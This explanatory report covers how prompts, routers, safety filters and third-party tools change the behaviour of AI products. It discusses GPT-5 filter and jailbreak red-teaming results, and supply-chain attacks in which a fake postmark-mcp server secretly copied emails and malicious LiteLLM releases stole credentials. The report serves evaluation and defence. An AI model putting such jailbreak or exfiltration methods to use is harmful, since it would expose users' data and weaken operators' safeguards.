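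The caching fault was in the orchestration layer. A model has no memory of a session beyond what the software puts in its input, so when the software discarded the earlier reasoning, the same model seemed forgetful. Single-question tests would have missed this fault because it appeared only as a session went on.

The word limit, which LeadDev describes, was meant to make the agent less verbose, but it also made the code worse. Perhaps the models had used the text between tool calls to plan their next steps. Anthropic said the instruction caused the problem in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have found nothing wrong. The problem affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

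Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its employees' use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the faults. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule. Two overlapped for almost two weeks, and none of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April. The complaints therefore resembled ordinary variation in user reports.

Anthropic made the model, the prompt and the orchestration software, and still needed weeks to find the causes. An insurer that builds its claims assistant on another company's model and an open-source framework would have much less information. If its customers began receiving worse answers, it would first have to find out which supplier had changed something.

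### How far a test result carries over, and for how long

A model's test results carry over best to a product that gives the model similar input and uses the same settings. In March 2026, the Claude Code changes gave people who used Claude inside Claude Code reason to distrust earlier results, but not companies that called the same models through the API. Results become less reliable the more the operator adds, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since a limit on the length of comments lowered code quality.

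Instructions can weaken a model's restrictions, as AlienChat's apparently did, or reduce its usefulness, as Claude Code's did. They can also repair a fault, as xAI's edits to Grok 4 were meant to do. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the difference between a model and a product by assuming that the product is always somewhat worse. A model test can still help an operator reject a poor model, but it cannot establish that the finished product is safe.

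Testing the product solves only part of the problem, because the result applies to the version tested. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a product once in a 30-day month, at a random time. The chance that the test falls within a particular 16-hour failure, the length of Grok's in July, is

16 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 2.2%

The test has about a 13% chance of running during a four-day fault like the one caused by Claude Code's word limit. It would also have to include prompts that expose the fault, such as extremist posts to reply to in Grok's case or long coding tasks in Claude Code's.

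Operators can improve these odds by rerunning the tests whenever they change the prompt, the settings or the orchestration code. This would suit planned edits such as the word limit, if the tests covered the whole product and its usual tasks. It would not have caught Grok's May failure, because the person who made the edit bypassed the review where such a test would normally happen. To catch unplanned changes, operators also need to check that the live instructions and settings match the tested versions.

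The home insurer could face the same problem after a routine edit, such as its product team adding an instruction to keep replies short. The assistant might then tell a customer that the policy covers a burst water heater but leave out the exclusion for gradual leaks. A list of only the names and versions of the model, documents and filters would not show the change. To notice the difference, the insurer would need a version number for the prompt and a test that asks about exclusions.

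## Filters that block and routers that choose the model

A filter can withhold a model's answer, and a router can send the request to a different model. Unlike an edit to the system prompt, these components can change what the user gets without changing the text a model receives.

### Where filters and routers act

A trained filter scores how likely a text is to fall into a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the score exceeds the operator's threshold, the software blocks the text, passes it to a slower and more accurate check, or alerts a human reviewer. A lower threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text.

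An input filter runs before the model, so it can check only the request, and a worried parent and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxic plant. An output filter checks the answer, so it can let through a harmless reply to a suspicious question. The drawback is that the user has to wait if the operator holds back the whole answer until the check ends. Alternatively, the operator can show the answer as the model generates it and cut it off if the filter finds a problem, but the user may already have read part of it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes both methods for users of products that other companies build on OpenAI's API.

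A router usually acts after the input filter and before the model. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a combination of a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

This choice affected safety as well as quality. OpenAI tested both models with known jailbreaks attached to requests about non-violent crime. The fast model gave unsafe answers in 6.6% of cases and the reasoning model in 0.5%. If the router had sent half of these requests to each model, the combined rate would have been

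0.5 × 6.6% + 0.5 × 0.5% ≈ 3.6%

If it had sent 90% of them to the fast model, the rate would have been about 6.0%. An outsider would therefore have needed to know how the router divided such requests to know how safe the product was. The division could also change, because OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models.

### What OpenAI announced and what users noticed

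OpenAI described GPT-5's router in the system card it published at launch, but Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Developers complained of poor performance, and many people blamed the router, which could choose a weaker and cheaper model. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and brought back the older GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, users could now also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer.

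On 2 September, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models mid-conversation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". It switched models for individual messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered much more than acute distress. Users had also identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which the September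 announcement had not mentioned.

Reports differ on how visible the switches were. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described a label showing that GPT-5 had answered while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that a switch became obvious only if users asked about it. The interface may have varied between devices or changed during the test. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that users could not turn the switching off and could not easily tell when it happened.

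There is a good argument for overriding the menu, since a person in crisis may not know which model would respond best and cannot reasonably be expected to find out. But this does not justify leaving the switch unclear. Labeling every switched answer and correcting the menu would have addressed part of the complaint without weakening the safeguard.

On 3 October, OpenAI's router began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling distress. An evaluator who had tested these conversations a week earlier would have tested a different model.

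### Model switching in late 2026

OpenAI has since removed much of the routing for difficult questions. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that it ended for the free and Go plans in December 2025. In mid-2026, ChatGPT could still send a request to the Thinking model when a paying user had selected Instant. Users could turn this off, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warned that the interface might not show any sign of brief reasoning.

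In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol so that one model handled both quick and longer answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported. On 14 September, OpenAI stopped automatically switching these subscribers from Instant to Thinking, but ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

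It is less clear whether safety switching continues on these plans. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that ChatGPT could switch automatically for safety. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence without announcing that the practice had ended. OpenAI may have stopped the switching, or it may have shortened the page. For organisations, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance features. On the Business plan, OpenAI warns that automatic reasoning can use up a customer's allowance even while Instant remains selected.

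ChatGPT also switches models for reasons unrelated to the question. When subscribers on the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, they get GPT-5.6 Thinking instead. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a fallback model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, that users could not select from the menu. In another forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users complained that a mini model was answering their Pro requests. Someone, apparently an OpenAI employee, replied that "account activity" could limit access to some models, but gave no details of the checks.

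A product could list all of these models among its components, and users still might not be able to tell which one had answered. They would need a label on each answer that names the model and explains any switch. Evaluators would also need the routing rules and the dates they changed.

### A safety argument that depends on filters

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as if it could. According to the OpenAI system card, the company supplemented safety training with two filters and bans on users who sought dangerous information.

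The first filter is a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology. It passes these to a reasoning model, which works out whether the content is too dangerous to show. The filters scan users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. They covered all ChatGPT and API traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version.

The card contains results for the model alone, for the filters alone, and for attacks on the larger system. Some of the attacks came from red teamers, who look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

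| Test | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from biology experts | 7.9% unsafe answers | Model alone |
| Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 4.3% unsafe answers | Model alone |
| Finding conversations about biology | 96.0% found; 73.7% of flags correct | First filter alone |
| Finding dangerous content in difficult cases | 83.8% found; 64.7% of flags correct | Second filter alone |
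| 19 biology experts attacking through the API | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of them with practically useful information | Model, with OpenAI's assessment that the filter would have blocked those 3 |

It is tempting to combine these figures. If the filters missed the same share of the model's unsafe answers as they missed in their own tests, the rate for the experts' prompts would fall to

7.9% × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 1.5%

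But OpenAI did not measure this figure, and the real one could be higher or lower. The tests used different material, and the second filter's test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so that filter might do better on ordinary attacks. It might also do worse on the answers that matter most, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model's training may also get past a filter. Running one set of prompts through the whole system would measure the figure directly.

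The attack tests came closer to this, but it is not always clear whether the filters were blocking answers during the tests. OpenAI reported that a prototype of its monitoring system was enabled in all the bioweapons campaigns it ran itself. But it also wrote that the filter "would have" blocked the three most serious answers from the API campaign, which suggests that it did not block them at the time. OpenAI used the same wording for the results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests. Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, concluded that the filter would have blocked 58, and attributed the other two to grading errors.

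Outside testers also found weaknesses in the combined safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found several jailbreaks that defeated the model's training without making its answers less capable, but the output filter flagged those answers. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the API and did not find an attack that evaded all the safeguards and produced high-quality answers.

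Together, these results support OpenAI's claim that the filters added protection, but they do not provide an overall failure rate for the finished product. OpenAI did not retest the filters for GPT-5 because it had already tested them for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. That was reasonable if GPT-5's answers resembled ChatGPT agent's, but a filter can perform differently on answers written in another style.

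Publishing results for more than one configuration need not be difficult. The same card reports factual errors with and without web browsing. OpenAI could likewise report its biology results with the filters on and off, while keeping secret the settings that would help an attacker.

### The same model by another route

Someone who uses the model through another company's product may get different protection. The product's developer selects the model directly, so ChatGPT's router is not involved. OpenAI's filters still run on gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI may not know who the end user is, so it added an optional field that lets developers attach an identifier to each user. If OpenAI detects misuse by one of these users, it can delay that person's answers until a check is complete, or block the person.

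The API also offered a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI stated that the filters cover all traffic to the full and mini models, but the statement did not mention nano. A developer who switched to nano to save money could not assume that the same filters applied.

OpenAI was also building a special access programme to give approved life scientists detailed answers to biology questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Safeguards would still block help with weapons. The model's name would stay much the same, but the results for the public version would no longer describe the version these scientists used.

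The difference is greatest when people download a model's weights, its trained parameters. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for companies to run on their own hardware or with a hosting provider. The download includes the model's safety training, which is part of the weights, but not any filter on the developer's servers. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add another filter, so only results for the model alone apply to it as downloaded.

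OpenAI still uses filters for biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, its Codex programming agent and the API. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT* explains that a check may delay an answer or prevent it from appearing. Users may see a notice and can report a mistaken block. The notices make individual blocks easier to recognise but do not show how often the filters are wrong.

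### Two error rates for the insurer's filter

Suppose the home insurer tests its claims assistant with 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with inventing water damage. The model alone complies with 4% of them, or 40. An output filter stops 90% of those 40 answers, leaving 4:

4% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.4%

The filter also blocks some harmless requests by mistake. If its false alarm rate is 0.5%, it will block 5,000 of every million harmless requests. One of these might come from a customer who asks whether the policy covers a fire that a neighbour started on purpose.

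Suppose the insurer could stop 95% of the harmful answers by lowering the filter's threshold, but this would raise the false alarm rate to 2%.

| Filter setting | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 40 | 0 |
| Normal | 4 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 2 | 20,000 |

If the insurer published only the share of harmful answers stopped, the strict setting would look better, and a filter that blocked every request would score 100%. The strict setting would prevent two more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, but it would also block 15,000 more harmless requests per million. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each harmful answer could do.

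It matters which error rate a company publishes. In OpenAI's test of its second filter, 35.3% of the flags were mistaken. That is a share of flagged cases, whereas a false alarm rate is a share of all harmless cases. A reader cannot convert one into the other without knowing how many harmless cases the test contained. The two rates can be very different. If the insurer's assistant, at its normal setting, received 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, the filter would correctly block 36 answers and wrongly block 5,000 requests, so more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes even though its false alarm rate was 0.5%.

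The 90% figure also needs a clear definition. Here it means 90% of the 40 harmful answers that the model gave. A supplier might instead report that its filter recognises 90% of all harmful requests. That filter would miss 100 of the 1,000 requests, and in the worst case those would include all 40 that the model complies with. The filter would then add no protection, because the model would have refused every request the filter caught.

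None of these rates applies when the filter is off. Suppose the insurer's router sends 20% of harmful requests to a cheaper model, and a configuration mistake leaves that route without a filter. If the cheaper model also complies with 4% of harmful requests, the overall rate becomes

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.12%

That is almost three times the published 0.4%, even though the filter still works as well as it did in the test. The insurer would therefore need to publish both error rates for each route, along with the threshold's version and whether the filter was on during the test. It would also need to check that the filter is still on in the live product.

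## Tools and gateways compromised in the supply chain

In the cases so far, companies changed their own products. Outsiders can also change a product through a supply-chain attack, in which they tamper with a component that the product's operator gets from someone else. Attackers did this to an email tool in September 2025 and to the LiteLLM gateway in March 2026. In both cases, operators had to find out whether they were running a harmful version, and a good component list would have helped some of them more than others.

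### An email tool that copied every message

Postmark, a service that sends email for other businesses, had published an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send messages. It had not released the server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a developer called "phanpak" copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name, "postmark-mcp".

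According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the tool worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at giftshop.club. The copies could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents. Developers may have had little time to come to trust the tool, as Koi said they had, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the harmful version.

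Nobody knows how many organisations lost emails. Koi guessed about 300 by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Neither figure counts users, since one organisation can download a package many times.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. The developer deleted the package from npm after the researchers made contact. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* pointed out that the deletion did not help organisations that had already installed the package, because their copies kept working. Koi and Postmark published warnings, and users had to search their own systems for the package and their email logs for messages to giftshop.club.

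### A gateway that stole credentials

LiteLLM, the gateway that Bradley and colleagues used in their insurance prototype, connects a product to many model providers, so the server it runs on tends to hold valuable keys.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through another program. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code, ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a particular version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, believe the pipeline picked up a compromised Trivy, which gave the attackers LiteLLM's credentials for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

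On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to outside servers. The code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even during installation.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research software, discovered the attack when a laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself endlessly. Without that bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

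FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how a compromised version of LiteLLM reached an engineer who had not chosen to install it. The code editor Cursor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the newest version six minutes after its upload. The engineer's own project used an older, safe version. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which at first attributed the processes to an ordinary fault but identified the malware at 11:40.

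In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM named the two versions, gave a command for checking which version a machine had, and supplied scripts for searching old build logs. It also reassured customers who used its official container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs to run, that the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions and was safe.

Many other users could have received the malware through a package that depended on LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. A developer who installed one of these packages might not have known that it depended on LiteLLM.

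### How long the attack lasted and whom it reached

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes and FutureSearch at 46, with PyPI blocking the packages at 11:25. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded the malicious version from PyPI at about 11:58, half an hour after the supposed block. PyPI also says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches the time of FutureSearch's email.

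An operator checking for exposure who searched only for installations in the first 46 minutes would have missed most of the attack. LiteLLM's own instructions were more cautious and covered everything installed until 16:00 UTC.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its shorter period, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the whole attack. PyPI estimated that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so the malicious versions made up a large share:

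119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 a minute

783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

In other words, nearly half of all installations took the newest version without anyone choosing it.

The number of organisations is less certain, because build systems often download the same package repeatedly. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines may have been exposed. CloudSEK cautioned that its numbers were a reconstruction and needed independent checks.

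At least one company, the AI training data supplier Mercor, confirmed a breach. Fortune reported that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

### Whether an ordinary SBOM would have listed them

An ordinary SBOM would probably have listed LiteLLM if it included indirect dependencies. Public advisories such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* name the two malicious versions, so a company with accurate SBOMs could have searched for them in minutes. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging package, had made this use of SBOMs familiar.

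But the SBOM would have to describe the version of the claims assistant that ran on 24 March. If the insurer rebuilt it the following week, the new SBOM would list a clean version of LiteLLM even though the attackers already had the insurer's keys. So the insurer would need to keep an SBOM for every build, including those it never released to customers.

An SBOM for a product also leaves out the tools that developers use to make it. The SBOM for the FutureSearch engineer's project would have listed a safe version of LiteLLM while the malicious version ran on the same laptop. Trivy would not normally appear in an SBOM for LiteLLM, because the scanner was part of the build pipeline rather than the finished package.

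Whether an SBOM would list postmark-mcp depends on how the operator installed it. If it was one of the product's declared packages, a tool that generates SBOMs would find it. But an operator can also add an MCP server by putting a command in a configuration file, and the software then downloads and starts the server. An SBOM based only on the declared packages would miss it. An asset inventory can easily miss such a server too, though Koi, which sells a product that monitors MCP servers, was too sweeping when it wrote that they do not appear in any asset inventory.

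Even a complete SBOM might not have raised suspicion, since the package had the same name as Postmark's genuine project. A reader would have needed to know who published the package and on which registry, and then check with Postmark.

An SBOM also cannot identify a malicious version before someone discovers it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public advisory for postmark-mcp, appeared on 26 September, nine days after version 1.0.16. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan of the later version 1.0.18, detected malware but no known vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are usually accidental flaws, but someone had added this code on purpose. If the insurer had checked its SBOM only against a list of vulnerabilities, it could have concluded that the package was safe.

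PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new versions, so that others have time to find malware. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, but not postmark-mcp 1.0.16, which went undetected for longer. Waiting can delay security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for vulnerabilities as well.

### A malicious release with a valid signature

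After March, LiteLLM strengthened its release process by separating the stages of its build pipeline and signing its container images so that users could verify where the images came from. But on 21 October 2026, by LiteLLM's account, the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The company removed the key from public view but did not revoke it. In October an attacker used it to obtain a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then pointed the release system at malicious code and used two engineers' stolen tokens to start and approve the release. Normally, an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release, but the company had relaxed this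 rule that week to publish fixes faster.

A valid signature shows that a release came from LiteLLM's pipeline and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is harmless. The malicious versions in March bypassed the usual release process and had no matching release on GitHub, which a careful user might have noticed, but the October malware came through that process.

The official container images, which had been safe in March, now contained the malware too. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images until 14:20 UTC. These labels move to new images as LiteLLM publishes new versions, so a component list that contained only "main-stable" would not show which image the operator had used that morning. Including the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, would identify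 it.

Operators had little time to react. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times and that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release.

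### Installed packages and remote services

An installed package stays the same until someone installs another version or alters the files. The operator has a copy that it can scan and compare with advisories. A remote MCP server runs on the supplier's computers, so the operator has no copy to scan, and the supplier can change what the server does without the operator installing anything.

If postmark-mcp had been a remote service, the extra line would have affected every user at once. Koi could not have found it by comparing package versions, because users would have had no package. But switching off the server would have stopped the copying immediately, whereas deleting the package from npm left installed copies running.

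Some components fall between these two arrangements. The MCP server on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop ran locally but downloaded its packages again when it reconnected, so a list of them made that morning could have been wrong by 10:58.

| Arrangement | When its code can change | What a list can record |
|---|---|---|
| Installed at a fixed version | When the operator installs another version | Name, publisher, version and digest |
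| Downloaded at each start | At the next start | The same details, but only for the last copy that ran |
| Remote service | At any time | Supplier, address, date of the last test and any version the supplier reports |

An operator can save the tool descriptions that a remote server provides and check them for changes. This would catch a new tool or a reworded description, but not a tool that starts secretly copying emails, because the supplier could change what the tool does without changing its description. Disclosing which company runs a remote tool and what data it receives is therefore especially useful.

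A single tool may involve both arrangements. The insurer could install an MCP server that passes messages to a remote email service, and a list of installed packages would leave out the company that runs that service.

### What a tool can read, write and send

A component's name and version do not show how much damage it could do. The home insurer's claims assistant might have three tools from the same supplier that carry very different risks.

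| Tool | Reads | Writes | Sends | Possible harm if an attacker alters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | Policy records | Nothing | Results to the model | The assistant gives false information about cover |
| Claim opening | Details of the claim | The insurer's claims records | Confirmation to the model | The insurer's records contain false claims |
| Email | Message text and addresses | Nothing | Email to any address | Customers' data reaches an outsider |

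The email tool could leak data without new permissions, as postmark-mcp did, because it already had to read each message and send it somewhere.

The table lists the permissions that each tool needs, but a tool may have more. LiteLLM needs keys for the model providers, but its malicious versions could search for any secret accessible from the affected machine, including database passwords. A useful disclosure would therefore state both what the tool is for and what its environment allows it to do.

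Bhardwaj (2026) explains in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that an MCP server describes the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the access they require. A server that offers to search files might also run commands on the computer, and MCP has no way to detect or prevent this.

The insurer could limit the damage by enforcing permissions outside the tool. If all email passed through a mail server that accepted only the customer's registered address as a recipient, the server would reject a blind copy to giftshop.club. A limit written into postmark-mcp would not have worked, because the attacker controlled that code. The insurer could also let the machine that runs LiteLLM connect only to approved addresses, which would probably have stopped the March malware from sending out what it had collected.

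Testers can also use permissions to decide what to measure. A test of the assistant's written answers would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the emails arrived and the model received the usual confirmation. Even the detailed log that Darapaneni and colleagues propose might have contained only the customer's address, since the server added the extra recipient after the model made its request. The email provider's log would have shown the copy. A system-level test of a tool that can send data therefore needs to record what leaves the product.

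Bhardwaj built a program called SkillFortify that checks whether a tool's code could go beyond the access it declares. Its test set contained 270 malicious and 270 harmless agent skills, which are third-party extensions that give an agent new abilities. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, of 96.15%. With no false alarms, the share of malicious skills it found must be

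0.9615 ÷ (2 − 0.9615) ≈ 92.6%

The program caught 250 of the 270 and missed 20. It may do worse on attacks unlike those in the test set. Broad permissions would also limit such a check. A tool that declares only that it can send email could send a blind copy without violating its declaration, so the declaration would also need to restrict recipients.

### How common harmful tools are

Researchers and companies scanned several collections of agent skills in early 2026. Bhardwaj summarises three of the counts:

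| Source | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild*, an academic study | 42,447 from several registries | At least one security vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, an academic study | 98,380 from several platforms | 157 confirmed as malicious | 0.16% |
| Koi | 2,857 in the OpenClaw marketplace | 341 identified as malicious | 11.9% |

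Bhardwaj treats the larger academic study as support for the 26.1% figure, but the two studies measured different things. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that someone might exploit, while a malicious skill is written to cause harm. The 26.1% also comes from an automated scanner with 86.7% precision, so about 13% of its detections were wrong. If that error rate applied to the whole survey, about 22.6% of skills would have a correctly identified vulnerability, not counting any that the scanner missed.

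Koi's share of malicious skills is about 75 times the academic one, mainly because a single campaign was responsible for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found in the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. Without them, Koi's count would be 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the academic result. The academic figure is therefore a better guide to the usual rate across platforms. Koi's result shows how quickly an attacker can add many malicious skills to a marketplace.

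These surveys count a skill that nobody uses the same as a popular one, so neither figure gives the chance that a particular operator will install something malicious. They also describe a registry at a single point in time. A survey of Python packages on 23 March would have counted LiteLLM as one harmless entry, although users were installing it 15 to 20 million times a week.

Bhardwaj's summary gives no separate rate for MCP servers, but attackers have continued to imitate official ones. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package called "mcp-server-postgres" that impersonated an official database server and sent out the computer's name when installed. The official package's name begins with its publisher's name, which the fake one omitted. An operator whose component list left out publishers' names could not use it to tell the two packages apart.

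## What AI law requires and what the makers of 30 agents publish

An operator that gets its model, filters and tools from other companies depends on those companies for information about them. The European Union's AI Act entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, to some documents about that model. The Act's documentation duties for the other components mostly concern high-risk systems. Most of the documents go to authorities or business partners rather than to the public.

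The European Commission's text of *Article 3* distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The home insurer would be both, because it assembles its claims assistant and then runs it.

A system is high-risk if it has one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Some systems in products that fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, are also high-risk. In insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the home insurer's claims assistant would probably not be high-risk. The insurer would have to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI system, but not which documents, filters and tools it used.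 A company that used similar components to rank job applicants would have a high-risk system and many more duties.

### Documents about the model

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must give information about the model to companies that build it into their own systems. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

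According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XI*, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, size, training data, computing resources and energy use, among other things. It also covers the tools and instructions that other companies need to integrate the model. The basic list does not mention system prompts, retrieval or filters.

Makers of systemic-risk models must add their evaluation results and, "where applicable", descriptions of their adversarial testing and of the system architecture, including how software components feed into one another. The architecture description could cover a filter or router that the model maker runs, but not components that other companies add later. For example, OpenAI could describe the filters on its own servers but not the home insurer's.

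The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which model makers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a model report that describes the measures that reduce risk. The report also includes the model maker's own system prompt, as part of explaining how the company intends the model to behave. The Code does not require customers who write different instructions to report them.

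A model's abilities can also affect its legal status. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in its assessment of whether the model poses systemic risk. That assessment covers the model's ability to use tools, but not the actual tools a customer connects.

The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists what a model maker must tell companies that build on its model, including what kinds of systems the model suits, how it can interact with outside software, and how much text it can take in at once. The list includes information about the data used for testing, but not the test results. Article 53 also generally requires the maker to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which should often mean sharing some results. But a maker could satisfy the list itself without revealing how often its model complies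 with harmful requests, or whether retrieved documents make it more likely to comply.

### Documents about a high-risk system

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries approve to assess products. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

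The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out what this documentation must contain, and it is much closer to a component list than the model annexes are. The provider must describe:

- any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and how it used, integrated or modified them;
- the versions of relevant software, and how the system interacts with outside software and other AI systems;
- the system architecture, including how software components feed into one another;
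- its testing procedures, with dated and signed reports;
- its cybersecurity measures and the relevant changes it makes during the system's life.

Annex IV does not mention system prompts, retrieval or filters. A careful provider would describe them anyway, since a recruitment tool's prompt could largely determine how it ranks applicants. Others might write only that a language model follows instructions, without including the instructions or their version. An inspector then could not tell from a signed test report whether it applied to the prompt in use.

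The European Commission's text of *Article 43*, which predates the 2026 amendments, lets providers assess their own compliance in every area of Annex III except biometrics. A recruitment tool could therefore reach the market without any outside expert reading its documentation.

Deployers receive instructions for use instead. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, these instructions cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, any changes planned in advance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs. The provider does not have to name the system's components.

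| Document | Who receives it | Tools | Retrieval, filters and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI, basic list | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Those needed to integrate the model | Not listed |
| Annex XI, additions for systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Possibly, under system architecture | Possibly, under system architecture |
| Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | Those needed to integrate the model | Not listed |
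| Annex IV | National authorities and notified bodies | Tools from third parties | Only under general headings such as architecture |
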